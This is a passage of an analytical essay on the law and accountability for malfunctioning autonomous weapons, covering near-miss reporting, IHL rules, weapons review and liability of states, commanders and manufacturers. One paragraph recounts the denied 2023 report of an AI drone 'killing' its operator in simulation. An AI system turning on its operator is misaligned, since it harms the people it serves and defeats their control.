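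*Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (Schraagen, 2024) describes the expectation that AI will take over dull, dirty and dangerous tasks, free scarce staff for more demanding work, and let forces replace a single remotely operated drone with many. If each machine needs a highly trained crew, that seems to defeat the purpose of buying autonomy, and an army short of people might reasonably prefer simpler weapons.

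The record so far is mixed. Schraagen recalls the "expert systems" of the 1980s, which were meant to reproduce a specialist's knowledge. In one study, technicians who used such a program to diagnose faults had to interpret vague instructions, work out what it was doing and correct it when it went wrong. Spayne and colleagues heard from developers of autonomous ships and cars who had left out manual controls and then had to add them or abandon their trials. By the US Air Force's count around 2011, keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people, even though no pilot was on board. Autonomy might have replaced some of them, because the Predator was remotely piloted and many of the 168 analysed its video.

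Spayne and colleagues conclude that autonomy does not fully solve staff shortages. People still need training to look after the system and step in during an emergency, and somebody has to check the data. Whether an army saves people overall probably depends on how many weapons share that work. Fifty specialists are a small burden for 10,000 identical munitions that would each otherwise need a pilot for half an hour, but a heavy one for 20 air-defence batteries that still need a crew around the clock. Autonomy may make these batteries faster, but the army should not expect their crews to be smaller or less skilled.

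### Learning from near misses

Even good tests and exercises leave faults for users to find. In 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood their clearance to approach an airport and narrowly missed a mountain near Washington. United warned its own pilots but nobody else. Six weeks after the near miss, on 1 December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and their airliner hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

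In response, American aviation authorities created a confidential reporting system in 1976. The space agency NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the regulator that can punish them. Staff remove names, look for patterns and send warnings. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how common a mistake is, but a single report can expose a confusing procedure.

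Armed forces could copy much of this, though they would have to keep many reports secret. A useful report would include the software version, the settings, the sensor recording and what the crew believed at the time. Other crews need a warning within hours, and designers need the recording. Armed forces also have to count uneventful missions, because three wrong matches in 50 missions are far more alarming than three in 50,000.

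Routine logs can provide some evidence. Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how operators accept a system's decisions. If an operator has approved 400 recommendations in a row, a supervisor can insert a false one in the next exercise and check whether the operator rejects it. Logs would also show how many attacks crews stopped, a number missing from the Patriot record.

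Punishing people for faults can discourage them from reporting any. In 2023, news media repeated a story that an American AI drone had "killed" its operator in a simulation. The Air Force said that no such simulation had taken place. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, argues that such a test would have been useful because it would have exposed the fault before anyone used the drone. He fears that if every failure brings calls to cancel a weapon, developers will disclose fewer failures. The makers of the F-22, for example, could have hidden its date-line fault by keeping the aircraft on one side of the line. His argument is a reason not to punish people who report faults, but it does not excuse officials who receive the reports and field the weapon without fixing the faults.

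A reusable drone can return with its recordings, but an autonomous munition destroys its recordings when it explodes. The munition could transmit the signal it matched, the match score and its position just before it dives. If jamming blocks the transmission, the army will learn of a wrong attack only if someone on the ground survives to report it.

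## When harm from a malfunction breaks the law of war

If someone survives to report a wrong attack and investigators find that the munition malfunctioned, the army will probably call it an accident. That label has no legal effect under international humanitarian law (IHL). An accident is not a justification, as van Benthem points out, and it is not among the circumstances that excuse a state under the general law of state responsibility. Lawyers judge the decisions people made, based on the information those people had or could reasonably have obtained at the time. IHL does not impose strict liability, which would make an army responsible for every civilian death however careful it had been.

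A mechanical fault may occasionally excuse a state's breach of the law of war. Pacholska (2022) writes in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, an event beyond a state's control that makes it impossible to comply with a duty. By contrast, she writes, a state may be responsible for a design failure that it overlooked when it reviewed the weapon. A state also cannot claim force majeure if it helped to cause the event or accepted the risk of it. A connector that cracks without warning might therefore qualify, but one that the army knows will crack once in 200 flights probably would not, because the army accepted that risk by fielding the weapon.

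Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it, but many of its rules are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

### What a malfunction does under each rule

Attackers may not direct an attack at civilians or civilian objects. If a guided bomb's fin jams and the bomb falls on a house beside an ammunition store, nobody directed it at the house, so lawyers would assess the deaths under the other rules. A harder case is a radar-hunting munition that misidentifies a ferry's radar as military and homes on the ferry, although no person chose the ferry as a target. Whether this breaks the ban depends on whether the ban has a mental element, which is a requirement about what the attacker knew or intended.

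Some scholars think the rule against directing attacks at civilians applies whatever the attacker's state of mind, because the treaty mentions wilfulness only when it defines the corresponding crime. Even a very careful attacker who hits civilians by mistake would then break the rule. Others think that "directing" an attack implies some intent, which an honest and reasonable mistake would rule out. Pacholska finds modest support for the second reading. In 2005, a commission that decided claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property. It found no violation because the evidence did not suggest that Eritrea had meant to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017, the High Court in London described the rule as a ban on "intentional attacks against civilians", though the case was about arms exports. New Zealand's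 military manual also treats an attack as lawful if the commander honestly believed that the target was military. This evidence is thin, but Pacholska found no sign of states taking the opposite position.

A separate rule bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. Occasional malfunctions cannot be enough, or the rule would ban every bomb. The ban can cover a weapon that regularly goes astray. Case Matrix Network, a database of international criminal law, quotes a judgment about home-made mortars, nicknamed "baby-bombs", that killed and injured civilians at Stari Vitez in Bosnia. The judges called them "blind weapons" because their irregular flight made them likely to hit non-military targets. The mortars always flew this way, so they had not malfunctioned. No general rule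 sets a failure rate above which an unreliable weapon becomes indiscriminate.

Using an ordinary weapon can also be unlawful in a particular place. The ICRC gives the example of an autonomous weapon that attacks a certain type of troop carrier. Activating it where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to set it off would be an indiscriminate attack. So would activating it without knowing which other objects could trigger a strike. Van Benthem notes that the law does not settle whether this test is objective or takes into account the commander's understanding of the weapon. Under an objective test, a commander who uses a weapon in conditions where nobody can direct it breaks the rule even without knowing about the problem.

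Proportionality depends on the harm that attackers may expect, and a known failure rate should affect that expectation. Suppose a commander plans to bomb an ammunition store and expects one civilian death if the bomb works. The guidance fails once in 20 drops, and the bomb would then hit a block of flats and kill about 40 people. The average toll is:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 40 = 2.95 deaths

A commander who counts only the harm from a working bomb therefore expects about a third of the average toll. The treaty does not prescribe this calculation, and the commander might argue that harm with a 5 per cent chance is not "expected". But the ICRC counts all reasonably foreseeable harm, and an army that has measured a failure rate can hardly call the failures unforeseeable.

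An autonomous weapon makes the calculation harder because it may strike several times in unknown places. If an army could add up the military advantage of a whole operation, 20 destroyed radars might seem to outweigh one wrecked ferry. The ICRC accepts that attackers may consider the wider plan if the strikes all serve one limited attack, such as destroying an air-defence network. Otherwise they have to assess each possible strike separately.

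The duty to take feasible precautions probably covers more malfunctions than any other rule, because it applies to preparation as well as to the final decision. In June 1998, Eritrean aircraft attacked the airport at Mekele in Ethiopia, but two of them dropped cluster bombs near a school in the town. The Eritrea Ethiopia Claims Commission, in its *Partial Award* (2004), did not find that Eritrea had deliberately targeted the neighbourhood, and accepted that inexperienced crews might have loaded the wrong data into both aircraft's computers. It still held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, which means an army can break the law through poor preparation even if it never meant to hit civilians.

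Pacholska uses an invented case to argue that artificial intelligence changes little here. Villagers carrying machetes flee from an armed group at night and approach a military base, where an automated gun identifies them as a threat. In one version, sentries look at the villagers and mistakenly confirm that they are hostile, and the commander orders the gun to fire. She sees no violation if nothing more could have been done in the time available. In the other version, the gun fires without this check, and the commander has broken the law by using a gun that skips a practicable check.

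Her second answer depends on sentries who can look. A munition searching 100 kilometres away has none, so its user could say that no check was feasible. The ICRC would not automatically accept that answer. If the army could have used a weapon that let someone check the target or stop the attack, the duty of precaution may require it to choose that weapon. Jamming may rule out such a weapon, though, and the commander then has to decide whether to attack at all. The ICRC also does not consider a built-in safeguard, such as a self-deactivation device, enough by itself.

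### Reasonable and unreasonable mistakes

In January 2020, days after Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic asked on the law blog EJIL: Talk! how international law treats officials who use lethal force by mistake. His answer depends on whether the mistake was only honest or also reasonable. Hathaway and Khan (2024) discuss this distinction in detail in *“Mistakes” in War*.

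Milanovic thinks IHL excuses honest and reasonable mistakes. No rule states this, but he infers it from the rules as a whole. Attackers who do everything the rules require have broken none of them, even if a civilian dies. Attackers who make an honest but unreasonable mistake have nearly always broken the duty of precaution, since a reasonable check would have revealed the error.

He illustrates this with two attacks from NATO's 1999 campaign against Yugoslavia. The American crew that bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade honestly believed it was a Yugoslav military supply office, because they were using an outdated map. Milanovic considers the mistake probably unreasonable because there were many feasible ways to avoid it. In the other attack, a NATO pilot fired a guided bomb at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge without knowing that a train was about to cross, and the bomb hit the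 train. The pilot saw that the bridge was still standing and fired again, hitting the train a second time. Ten people died. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal disagreed over whether the second shot was reckless but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate.

The bridge attack is a useful comparison for malfunctions. A commander whose first munition dives on a ferry may have made a reasonable mistake. If the commander launches an identical munition ten minutes later, after hearing about the ferry, a second mistake will be much harder to call reasonable.

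Milanovic also argued that states pay victims without admitting liability, which suggests that they do not regard reasonable mistakes as violations. Pacholska rejects this argument because states pay in the same way after obvious violations. She still reaches his conclusion, based on the case law and the old legal principle that nobody has to do the impossible.

Van Benthem argues that the ban on attacking civilians can cover mistaken attacks as well as deliberate ones, and she sets out two interpretations of how far it extends. On the narrow interpretation, a mistaken attack breaks the ban only if the attacker was reckless, meaning they knew the target might be civilian and attacked anyway. On the broad interpretation, negligence is enough, so the attack also breaks the ban if the attacker had no doubt about the target but should have, given the available information.

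Much of the dispute over whether recklessness or negligence is enough becomes clearer when each kind of violation is considered separately. A state can breach the duty of precaution through carelessness, because what was feasible does not depend on what anyone believed. For the ban on attacking civilians, van Benthem leaves open the choice between recklessness and negligence. A war crime requires more than carelessness. Hathaway and Khan find strong support in the ICRC's commentaries and the Yugoslavia tribunal's judgments for treating recklessness, but not ordinary negligence, as enough. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, so an honest mistake can be a defence there even if it was unreasonable.

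The tribunal did not draw the line between recklessness and negligence very clearly. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the judges said that recklessness was enough and mere negligence was not. Yet Case Matrix Network also quotes them as saying that the prosecution must show that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" of the victims' civilian status. "Should have been aware" is how lawyers usually describe negligence. However, the judges added the demanding condition that, in doubtful cases, no reasonable person could have taken the victim for a combatant.

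The American legal scholar Jens Ohlin objects to using recklessness at all. Commanders who lawfully bomb an ammunition store often know that a few civilians nearby will die. If knowingly risking civilian deaths counts as intentionally attacking civilians, he argues, every such attack becomes unlawful and the proportionality rule loses its purpose. Hathaway and Khan reply that incidental deaths are a separate matter. Van Benthem's version of recklessness supports them, because it concerns doubt about whether the target is civilian. A commander who is sure the target is an ammunition store has no such doubt, even when civilians live nearby.

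Even so, recklessness is hard to apply to malfunctions. In one of its later cases, the tribunal required a person who gave an order to be aware of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime would follow. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 launches does not make a wrong attack substantially likely in any one launch. But an army that launches 1,000 such munitions has a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrong attack (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If courts consider each launch separately, nobody is reckless, even though the army as a whole could expect to hit the wrong thing at least once. Judges who dealt with snipers and artillery had little reason to consider this problem.

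### One ferry in three versions

An imaginary army launches a radar-hunting munition with no radio link along a coast. At 14:10 a ferry crosses the search area, using a new navigation radar with unusually spaced pulses. The spacing makes the munition's receiver freeze, and its software wrongly reports a match with an enemy air-defence radar. The munition dives on the ferry and kills nine passengers. According to the timetable, the ferry would have been in port by 14:30.

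The malfunction and the deaths are the same in each version, and only people's knowledge differs:

- **Undiscoverable.** The ferry's radar is the first of its kind, and its owners switched it on that morning. Testers had tried the munition against every civilian radar on sale and thousands of artificial signals, but never this spacing.
- **Reported but not passed on.** Testers had tried the new radar a month earlier and seen the receiver freeze. Their report recommends keeping the munition away from ferries that carry the radar, but it never left an office in the capital, and the unit's instructions do not mention it.
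- **Known to the commander.** The commander has read the report and knows that the ferry carries the radar, but launches at 14:00 anyway.

| Rule | Undiscoverable | Reported but not passed on | Known to the commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on attacking civilians | No breach, unless the rule has no mental element | Probably a breach only if negligence is enough | Breach, even if the rule requires recklessness |
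| Ban on weapons indiscriminate by nature | No breach | No breach, since the munition works away from this radar | No breach, for the same reason |
| Ban on indiscriminate attacks | Breach only on an objective test | Depends on the test and on whose knowledge counts | Breach |
| Proportionality | No breach, as nobody could expect the deaths | Depends on whose expectations count | Breach, as the expected deaths bring no military advantage |
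| Feasible precautions | No breach | Probably a breach by the state | Clear breach |

Few real faults are as hard to discover as the one in the first version. Officials could have worked out the Patriot's time limit at Dhahran from data they already had, and the sheared pins at Lohatla were visible once someone looked. An army that relies on this defence would have to show that it tested properly, and it could not use the defence for long, because after the first ferry it would know that something was wrong, even if its engineers needed months to find the cause.

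The second version is the hardest to judge. According to the ICRC, commanders must use information from all sources reasonably available to them. A report in a distant office is arguably not available to a commander who has no reason to suspect that it exists, and officers may normally rely on the documents that come with a weapon. So the commander probably did nothing wrong. But the testers and the officials who failed to forward the report also work for the state, and under the law of state responsibility their conduct counts as the state's own. Sending a one-page warning was plainly feasible. It is less certain that a court would combine one official's knowledge with another's decision to attack, since the treaty addresses the duty to take feasible precautions mainly to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It seems that a court should, because otherwise a state could avoid its duties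 by keeping its testers' findings from its commanders.

If the manufacturer alone had the report, the case against the state would be weaker, because a private company is not normally part of the state. Lawyers would then ask whether the army had requested the test results before buying the munition.

The choice between recklessness and negligence matters because, if recklessness were the only standard, an army would be legally safer the less it knew. That would give it a reason to test less and leave awkward reports unread. A negligence standard removes that advantage, as does the duty of precaution, which obliges attackers to look for information as well as use what they have.

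In the third version, the commander could have avoided the deaths by waiting half an hour. But knowing about a fault does not make every later use of the weapon unlawful. Suppose the commander checks the timetable and launches at 14:40, but the ferry has left port again without notice. This could well be a reasonable mistake, because the commander took a sensible precaution against the known fault. Commanders who know about a fault must act on it, and whether they broke the law then depends on whether they did enough.

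### Legal review before the weapon enters service

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States also conducts legal reviews of its weapons under its own policy. Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, so they do not have to reject a rifle because a soldier could aim it at a civilian.

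Reviewers have to understand what the weapon will do, so they need reliability data. A failure rate alone is not enough. Two munitions may both fail once in 100 flights, but if one fails by falling into the sea and the other by diving on ferries, a reviewer should treat them very differently. The reviewer also needs to know how many trials produced the figure and where they took place. Article 36 does not specify how reliable a weapon must be, so a reviewer has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the expected use.

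Even a careful review can be wrong if its data are wrong. A reviewer who accepted the manufacturers' figures for the M85 bomblet, for example, would have greatly underestimated how many duds it left at some sites in Lebanon.

A reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions, such as use only over open sea. These conditions must reach the people who use the weapon, or they will go unread, like the report about the ferry radar. Van Benthem sees informing users as one of the main benefits of legal review. If a review gives commanders clear information about where a weapon is safe to use and what the warning signs are, courts can fairly expect them to know it.

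The ICRC says that a state must review a weapon again after any modification that changes its function or effects. For an autonomous weapon, this includes any change in how it selects or engages targets, even one that results from machine learning. Bulgaria has told other governments that a weapon that learns in the field might need another review. Retrained target recognition would require a new review, unlike a new map colour. If developers retrain the software every few weeks, reviewers will either delay useful corrections or approve versions they have barely examined. One solution is to agree beforehand which kinds of update are minor, though a small change in a classifier's training can have large effects.

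A weapon's expected use can also change while the weapon stays the same, as it did when Patriot crews in Saudi Arabia ran their batteries for days. Discovering a fault likewise changes only what people know about the weapon. Article 36 does not clearly require a second review in either case. A careful state would carry one out anyway, and even without a review, its commanders would have to take the new information into account as a precaution.

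Another weakness of reviews is that each state judges its own weapons and rarely publishes the result. The ICRC considers reviews necessary but not sufficient, partly because states disagree about what the existing rules require of autonomous weapons.

### Are unpredictable weapons unlawful by nature?

The ICRC holds that some autonomous weapons are unlawful wherever anyone uses them. Only people can make legal judgments, and an autonomous weapon needs no person after activation, so the ICRC treats each strike as part of an attack that began at activation. The user must therefore ensure at that moment that every possible strike would be lawful. The ICRC concludes that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, because the user then cannot make that assessment.

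The ICRC applies this to weapons whose behaviour can change through machine learning after an attack begins, and to complex swarms, in which many drones react to one another. A commander could predict a swarm's behaviour only as a set of probabilities, and it doubts that such a prediction is enough to direct the swarm lawfully.

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, made the best-known case against this view in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He argues that a weapon is unlawful by nature only if no one could ever direct it at a military objective. Even a weapon that could not tell soldiers from civilians might be lawful in a desert or at sea, if no civilians were there. A commander who used it in a city would be acting unlawfully, but that would not make the weapon itself unlawful.

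The United States takes a similar position. Its law of war manual does not treat autonomy as a legal defect, and it places legal duties on people, not on weapons. As Pacholska notes, the manual requires commanders to decide in good faith on the information available to them. At a 2017 diplomatic meeting in Geneva, the US delegation said that the commander is responsible in all cases for authorising the release of a weapon in accordance with IHL. On this view, the rules on indiscriminate attacks, proportionality and precautions already cover unreliable weapons.

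Schmitt considers a weapon lawful if it can be used lawfully in at least one setting, whereas the ICRC says that people must be able to use it lawfully in all its normal or expected circumstances. Suppose a navy buys a drone with opaque target recognition for use at sea and near ports, and the drone works well over open sea but unpredictably near ports. Schmitt would allow the navy to keep the drone and use it at sea. The ICRC would object if the navy planned to use it near ports, and might object even if the navy planned to use it only at sea, because nobody can explain how the drone recognises targets.

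Older weapons whose users also do not see the moment they strike can help test both arguments. A person who lays a mine does not know who will step on it, or when. States did not treat this as unlawful in itself. In 1907 they agreed that a sea mine must become harmless if it breaks loose from its mooring, and that a torpedo must become harmless if it misses. They later restricted land mines, and most then banned anti-personnel mines by treaty. Schmitt's side could say that the treaty would have been unnecessary if these mines had already been unlawful by nature, and that many anti-vehicle mines are still lawful. The ICRC could answer that states needed the treaty because the general rules had failed to protect people.

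Mines also show a gap in the ICRC's emphasis on understanding. Anyone can understand a pressure plate and predict what will set it off, but the mine is still dangerous because it will explode under a child as well as a soldier. A user therefore needs to know who will be near the weapon as well as how it works.

Long-range missiles are a harder test for the ICRC. A cruise missile that flies 1,000 kilometres at 800 kilometres an hour is in the air for 75 minutes, longer than some loitering munitions, and civilians may arrive at the target in that time. Nobody regards it as unlawful for that reason. But the commander chose a particular building and knows that likely misses will land around it, so he or she can draw a circle on a map and find out who lives inside. An autonomous munition could mistakenly hit any object in its search area that resembles its target, and there may be no list of those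 objects.

In May 1995, Croatian Serb forces fired Orkan rockets, which carry cluster bomblets, into Zagreb, killing seven people. The Yugoslavia tribunal found that the rockets could not hit a specific target from that distance, which was close to the limit of their range. The judges relied on the firing distance as well as the rocket's characteristics, so the case supports Schmitt's view that the same weapon can be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another. It also supports the ICRC's view that users must understand their weapons. Van Benthem writes that one would naturally expect an experienced commander to know the Orkan's effects, but doubts that it is fair yet to expect the same for autonomous weapons.

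The ICRC's argument about probabilities seems too broad. Artillery crews also know only roughly where a shell will land, but they can use their guns lawfully because someone has measured the spread. A swarm would be no more indiscriminate than artillery if testers had measured it just as well in the conditions where a navy meant to use it. The requirement to ensure that every possible strike is lawful would also be impossible to meet if taken literally, since any weapon can malfunction. The ICRC softens it by referring to reasonably foreseeable changes and to a user who is "reasonably satisfied". With those qualifications, it fairly describes what precaution and distinction already require of someone who activates a weapon and then cannot intervene.

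Under current law, Schmitt and the United States therefore make the stronger case when they argue that autonomy does not make a weapon inherently unlawful. But their approach works only if commanders know the conditions in which the weapon is reliable. If nobody knows where an opaque weapon's test results stop applying, a commander acting in good faith could unknowingly use it where it is unreliable.

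Both sides would probably agree that releasing such a weapon over a busy harbour is unlawful. They disagree about who has to prevent it. If the weapon is unlawful by nature, a legal reviewer must reject it before any unit receives it. If only the use is unlawful, the weapon enters service, and every commander who receives it has to recognise the harbours where it must not fly.

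## Who answers for the harm

If an autonomous munition malfunctions over a busy harbour and sinks a ferry, the victims' families could seek redress from the state that used it, the people who launched it or the company that built it. A malfunction rarely frees the state from responsibility, but it often protects individuals from a war crimes charge. American law shields the manufacturer for reasons mostly unrelated to whether the weapon worked.

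### The state

The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, says a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Intent or carelessness matters only if the rule in question includes it. Genocide requires intent, for example, while the duty of precaution depends on what was feasible.

A state can also be responsible for failing to act. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters badly damaged two British destroyers. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid them, but it held Albania responsible because Albania knew, or must have known, about the mines and warned nobody. An army is in a similar position if its testers know that a munition attacks ferries and tell no one.

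Attributing an attack to a state is usually simple, because soldiers are part of the state and an attack by its armed forces is the state's act. Some writers think autonomy complicates this. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) considers it difficult to attribute a weapon's unpredictable actions to a state. The legal scholar Bérénice Boutin has argued that if nobody can intervene after launch, the link between human conduct and the breach is too weak. She would instead apply the rule normally used for private groups working for a government, and treat the weapon as acting under the state's direction and control.

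Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, finds this unnecessary and inconsistent. Boutin accepts that a state answers for a supervised weapon, even if the supervisor has little real chance to stop it, because officials decided to use it. But officials also decide to use an unsupervised weapon. Gaeta adds that the commission deliberately left causation out of its test for attribution, so it is enough that the people who launched the weapon were acting for the state. Her argument is convincing, because on the opposite view a state could weaken its legal link to an attack by removing the operator.

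### When a malfunction counts as force majeure

Under Article 23 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state that has broken a rule can plead force majeure if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, made it materially impossible to comply. The state cannot use this plea if it helped to cause the situation or assumed the risk of it.

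A careful state will seldom need this excuse. If nobody could have discovered the fault that made the munition dive on the ferry, the state has met its duty to take every feasible precaution. It needs the excuse only if the ban on attacking civilians applies regardless of what the attacker knew, which is Gaeta's view.

Past cases differ on whether a state must answer for accidental harm. Albader (2023) describes a French warship whose crew killed an American on a passing ship during firing practice in 1906. France had not intended any harm, but it had to pay because it had been careless. However, according to a United Nations study that she cites, force majeure may apply if an aircraft in unavoidable distress accidentally releases its bombs.

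Albader nevertheless argues that the plea should always fail for autonomous weapons. She says earlier accidents, such as the one involving the gun at Lohatla, have put states on notice that such weapons malfunction. But according to the official account, the crew had set that gun to manual and a mechanical link broke. Her argument also seems too broad, since a particular aircraft crash can be unforeseen even though everyone knows that aircraft sometimes crash.

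She also argues that a malfunction is never beyond a state's control, because the state chose to deploy the weapon and so assumed the risk. The disagreement is partly about timing. Compliance is impossible once the munition is diving, because nobody can stop it, although the army could have left it in its crate an hour earlier. But a state also chooses to send up the aircraft that later releases its bombs by accident, and if that choice always defeated the plea, the plea could not cover the accident in the study.

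For comparison, Albader cites the treaty on damage from space objects, which makes a launching state absolutely liable for harm on the ground. That treaty arguably weakens her argument, because states agreed to liability for falling satellites by signing it and have signed nothing similar for weapons.

Her best argument is that force majeure cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule that states may never set aside. In 2022 the commission listed the basic rules of IHL among these norms. If the ban on attacking civilians is one of those basic rules, no malfunction can excuse a breach of it. Even if a plea of force majeure succeeds, the articles leave open whether the state must compensate victims for their material losses.

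The greater obstacle for the families is finding a court. States are generally immune from claims in one another's courts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity against Italian claims over massacres and forced labour in the Second World War. A claim between states avoids this problem, but the families then depend on their own government to bring it.

### Operators and commanders

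Gaeta argues that an individual who uses an autonomous weapon carries out the attack, just as with any other weapon, even if the weapon malfunctions. The prosecution will struggle to prove the mental element, meaning what that person knew and intended.

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Additional Protocol I requires that the attacker acted "wilfully", which the Yugoslavia tribunal read more broadly. For an attack that hits a ferry, the differences look roughly like this:

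| What the person thinks at launch | Rome Statute | Additional Protocol I, as the tribunal read it |
|---|---|---|
| "I want to hit the ferry" | Guilty | Guilty |
| "It will almost certainly hit the ferry" | Guilty | Guilty |
| "It may well hit the ferry, and I accept that" | Disputed | Probably guilty |
| Has not thought of the ferry, but should have | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |

Most malfunctions belong in the last two rows. *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), by the legal scholar Marta Bo, concentrates on people who knowingly accept a risk to civilians. Many European legal systems treat this as a form of intent, called *dolus eventualis*, and Bo argues that the war crime of attacking civilians should cover it. Suppose a commander has read that a munition dives on civilian ships in one flight out of five, and launches it into a crowded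 strait anyway. The commander does not want to hit a ferry and is far from certain to hit one. The strict reading is hard to defend here because it makes the launch no crime, whereas under Bo's reading it could be one.

She concedes that this would help only in particular circumstances. A person has to be aware of a risk to accept it, and working with an autonomous system can reduce that awareness. For example, the operators who fired on the Tornado saw a missile on their screen and had no reason to think they were risking the lives of two British airmen.

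Failing to stop an attack raises a separate problem. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2022) describes a hypothetical weapon programmed to attack tanks that heads for a bus full of civilians while the operator does nothing. The treaties describe war crimes as actions, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack. Most national legal systems can also convict someone who had a duty to act and did not, and Additional Protocol I requires states to punish grave breaches that result from such failures. But lawyers disagree about whether the Rome Statute allows convictions for failing to act. To be responsible, the operator must also have been able to stop the attack. If a command takes two seconds to reach the munition and the operator notices the bus one second before impact, nobody can blame the operator for failing to stop it.

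Bo also points out that neither treaty makes it a crime to break the duty of precaution. This gap matters for malfunctions because a state can break the law through a careless test or an unread report even though no individual has committed a war crime.

An attack with ordinary weapons can break the law of war without being judged a war crime. After an American aircraft destroyed the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015, killing 42 people, US investigators found that some personnel had broken the law of war but had not committed a war crime, because nobody had known that the target was a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none. National law can go further, since many countries punish negligent killing. In 2023 an Iranian court sentenced the commander of the missile unit that had shot down a Ukrainian airliner to 13 years in prison, though many of the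 victims' families called the trial a sham.

Command responsibility seems to avoid the problem of intent. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable for their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent. The Lieber Institute's article says the doctrine fails for autonomous weapons because it assumes human subordinates, but later recommends it as a key way to hold commanders to account.

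The first statement is closer to the law. Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and a munition can neither be a subordinate nor commit a crime. If an operator launches a munition hoping to hit a ferry, the operator's commander may be liable for not preventing the attack. But if the operator did everything properly and the receiver froze, the commander had no crime to prevent.

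Developers are even harder to hold responsible. Gaeta points out that they usually work in peacetime, whereas a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict. Bo thinks they could be liable if they were able to understand and foresee the risk of a crime involving the weapon, because their choices continue to control it in use. Gaeta suggests that a serious failure to carry out a legal review might one day make the individuals involved criminally responsible, but says this idea still needs exploring.

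### Manufacturers and the Vincennes suit

If a car's brakes fail, the injured can sue the company that made them. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, some of the passengers' families similarly sued several companies in the United States for alleged defects in the Aegis combat system. They also sued the US government for the crew's negligence.

American law lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but not over the "combatant activities" of the armed forces in time of war. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court held that this exception covered the shootdown, although Congress had not declared war. It reasoned that the United States owes no duty of reasonable care in combat to the people against whom it directs force, even if it has mistaken who they are. The court also protected the companies that built Aegis, because making them pay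 for a design defect would create the same duty of care that Congress had ruled out. It therefore dismissed the suit without deciding whether Aegis was defective.

Manufacturers have a second protection, the government contractor defence. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned when his helicopter crashed into the sea. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

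- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The last condition encourages a company to disclose known faults, but not to look for unknown ones. The first is hard to apply to software that learns from examples. Suppose the army asks for a drone that recognises 95 per cent of tanks, and the company chooses the training pictures. If the drone attacks tractors because of a feature it learned from those pictures, nobody approved that feature. The army approved only a score, so a court could reasonably decide that the specification was not precise enough and refuse the defence.

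That would matter mostly for accidents in training, because in war the combatant-activities exception may protect the company anyway. In 1993 a federal court in California dismissed a suit by the families of Marines killed in the Gulf War when an American Maverick missile hit their vehicle. It did so even though the families alleged a manufacturing defect, and the usual contractor defence does not cover a missile that departs from its own specification.

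The United States compensated the relatives of the Iranian passengers through a diplomatic settlement. Iran had taken the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two governments settled in February 1996, before the court ruled. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each wage-earner and $150,000 for each of the others. It described the payments as voluntary and admitted no legal liability. The families had waited more than seven years, and no court had examined how the ship's crew and computers contributed to the mistake.

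### Is anyone fairly to blame?

Some philosophers think the problem is moral as well as legal. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be blamed for each wrongful death. He thought nobody could fairly be blamed for such a death when an autonomous weapon caused it. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong target, and they do not control what it learns. The commander gave the order, but the more the weapon decides for itself, the less the order determines whom it kills. The weapon cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

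In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman replies that responsibility in war has always been shared. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier who raped a 14-year-old Iraqi girl and murdered her and her family in 2006. Green had told an army combat stress team that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and his battalion commander had heard it too, but the army kept him on duty. Green was guilty, and Schieman thinks Green's superiors were also to blame for leaving a plainly unfit man in combat. In the same way, he argues, people who give a task to a weapon are responsible for knowing whether it can do the task.

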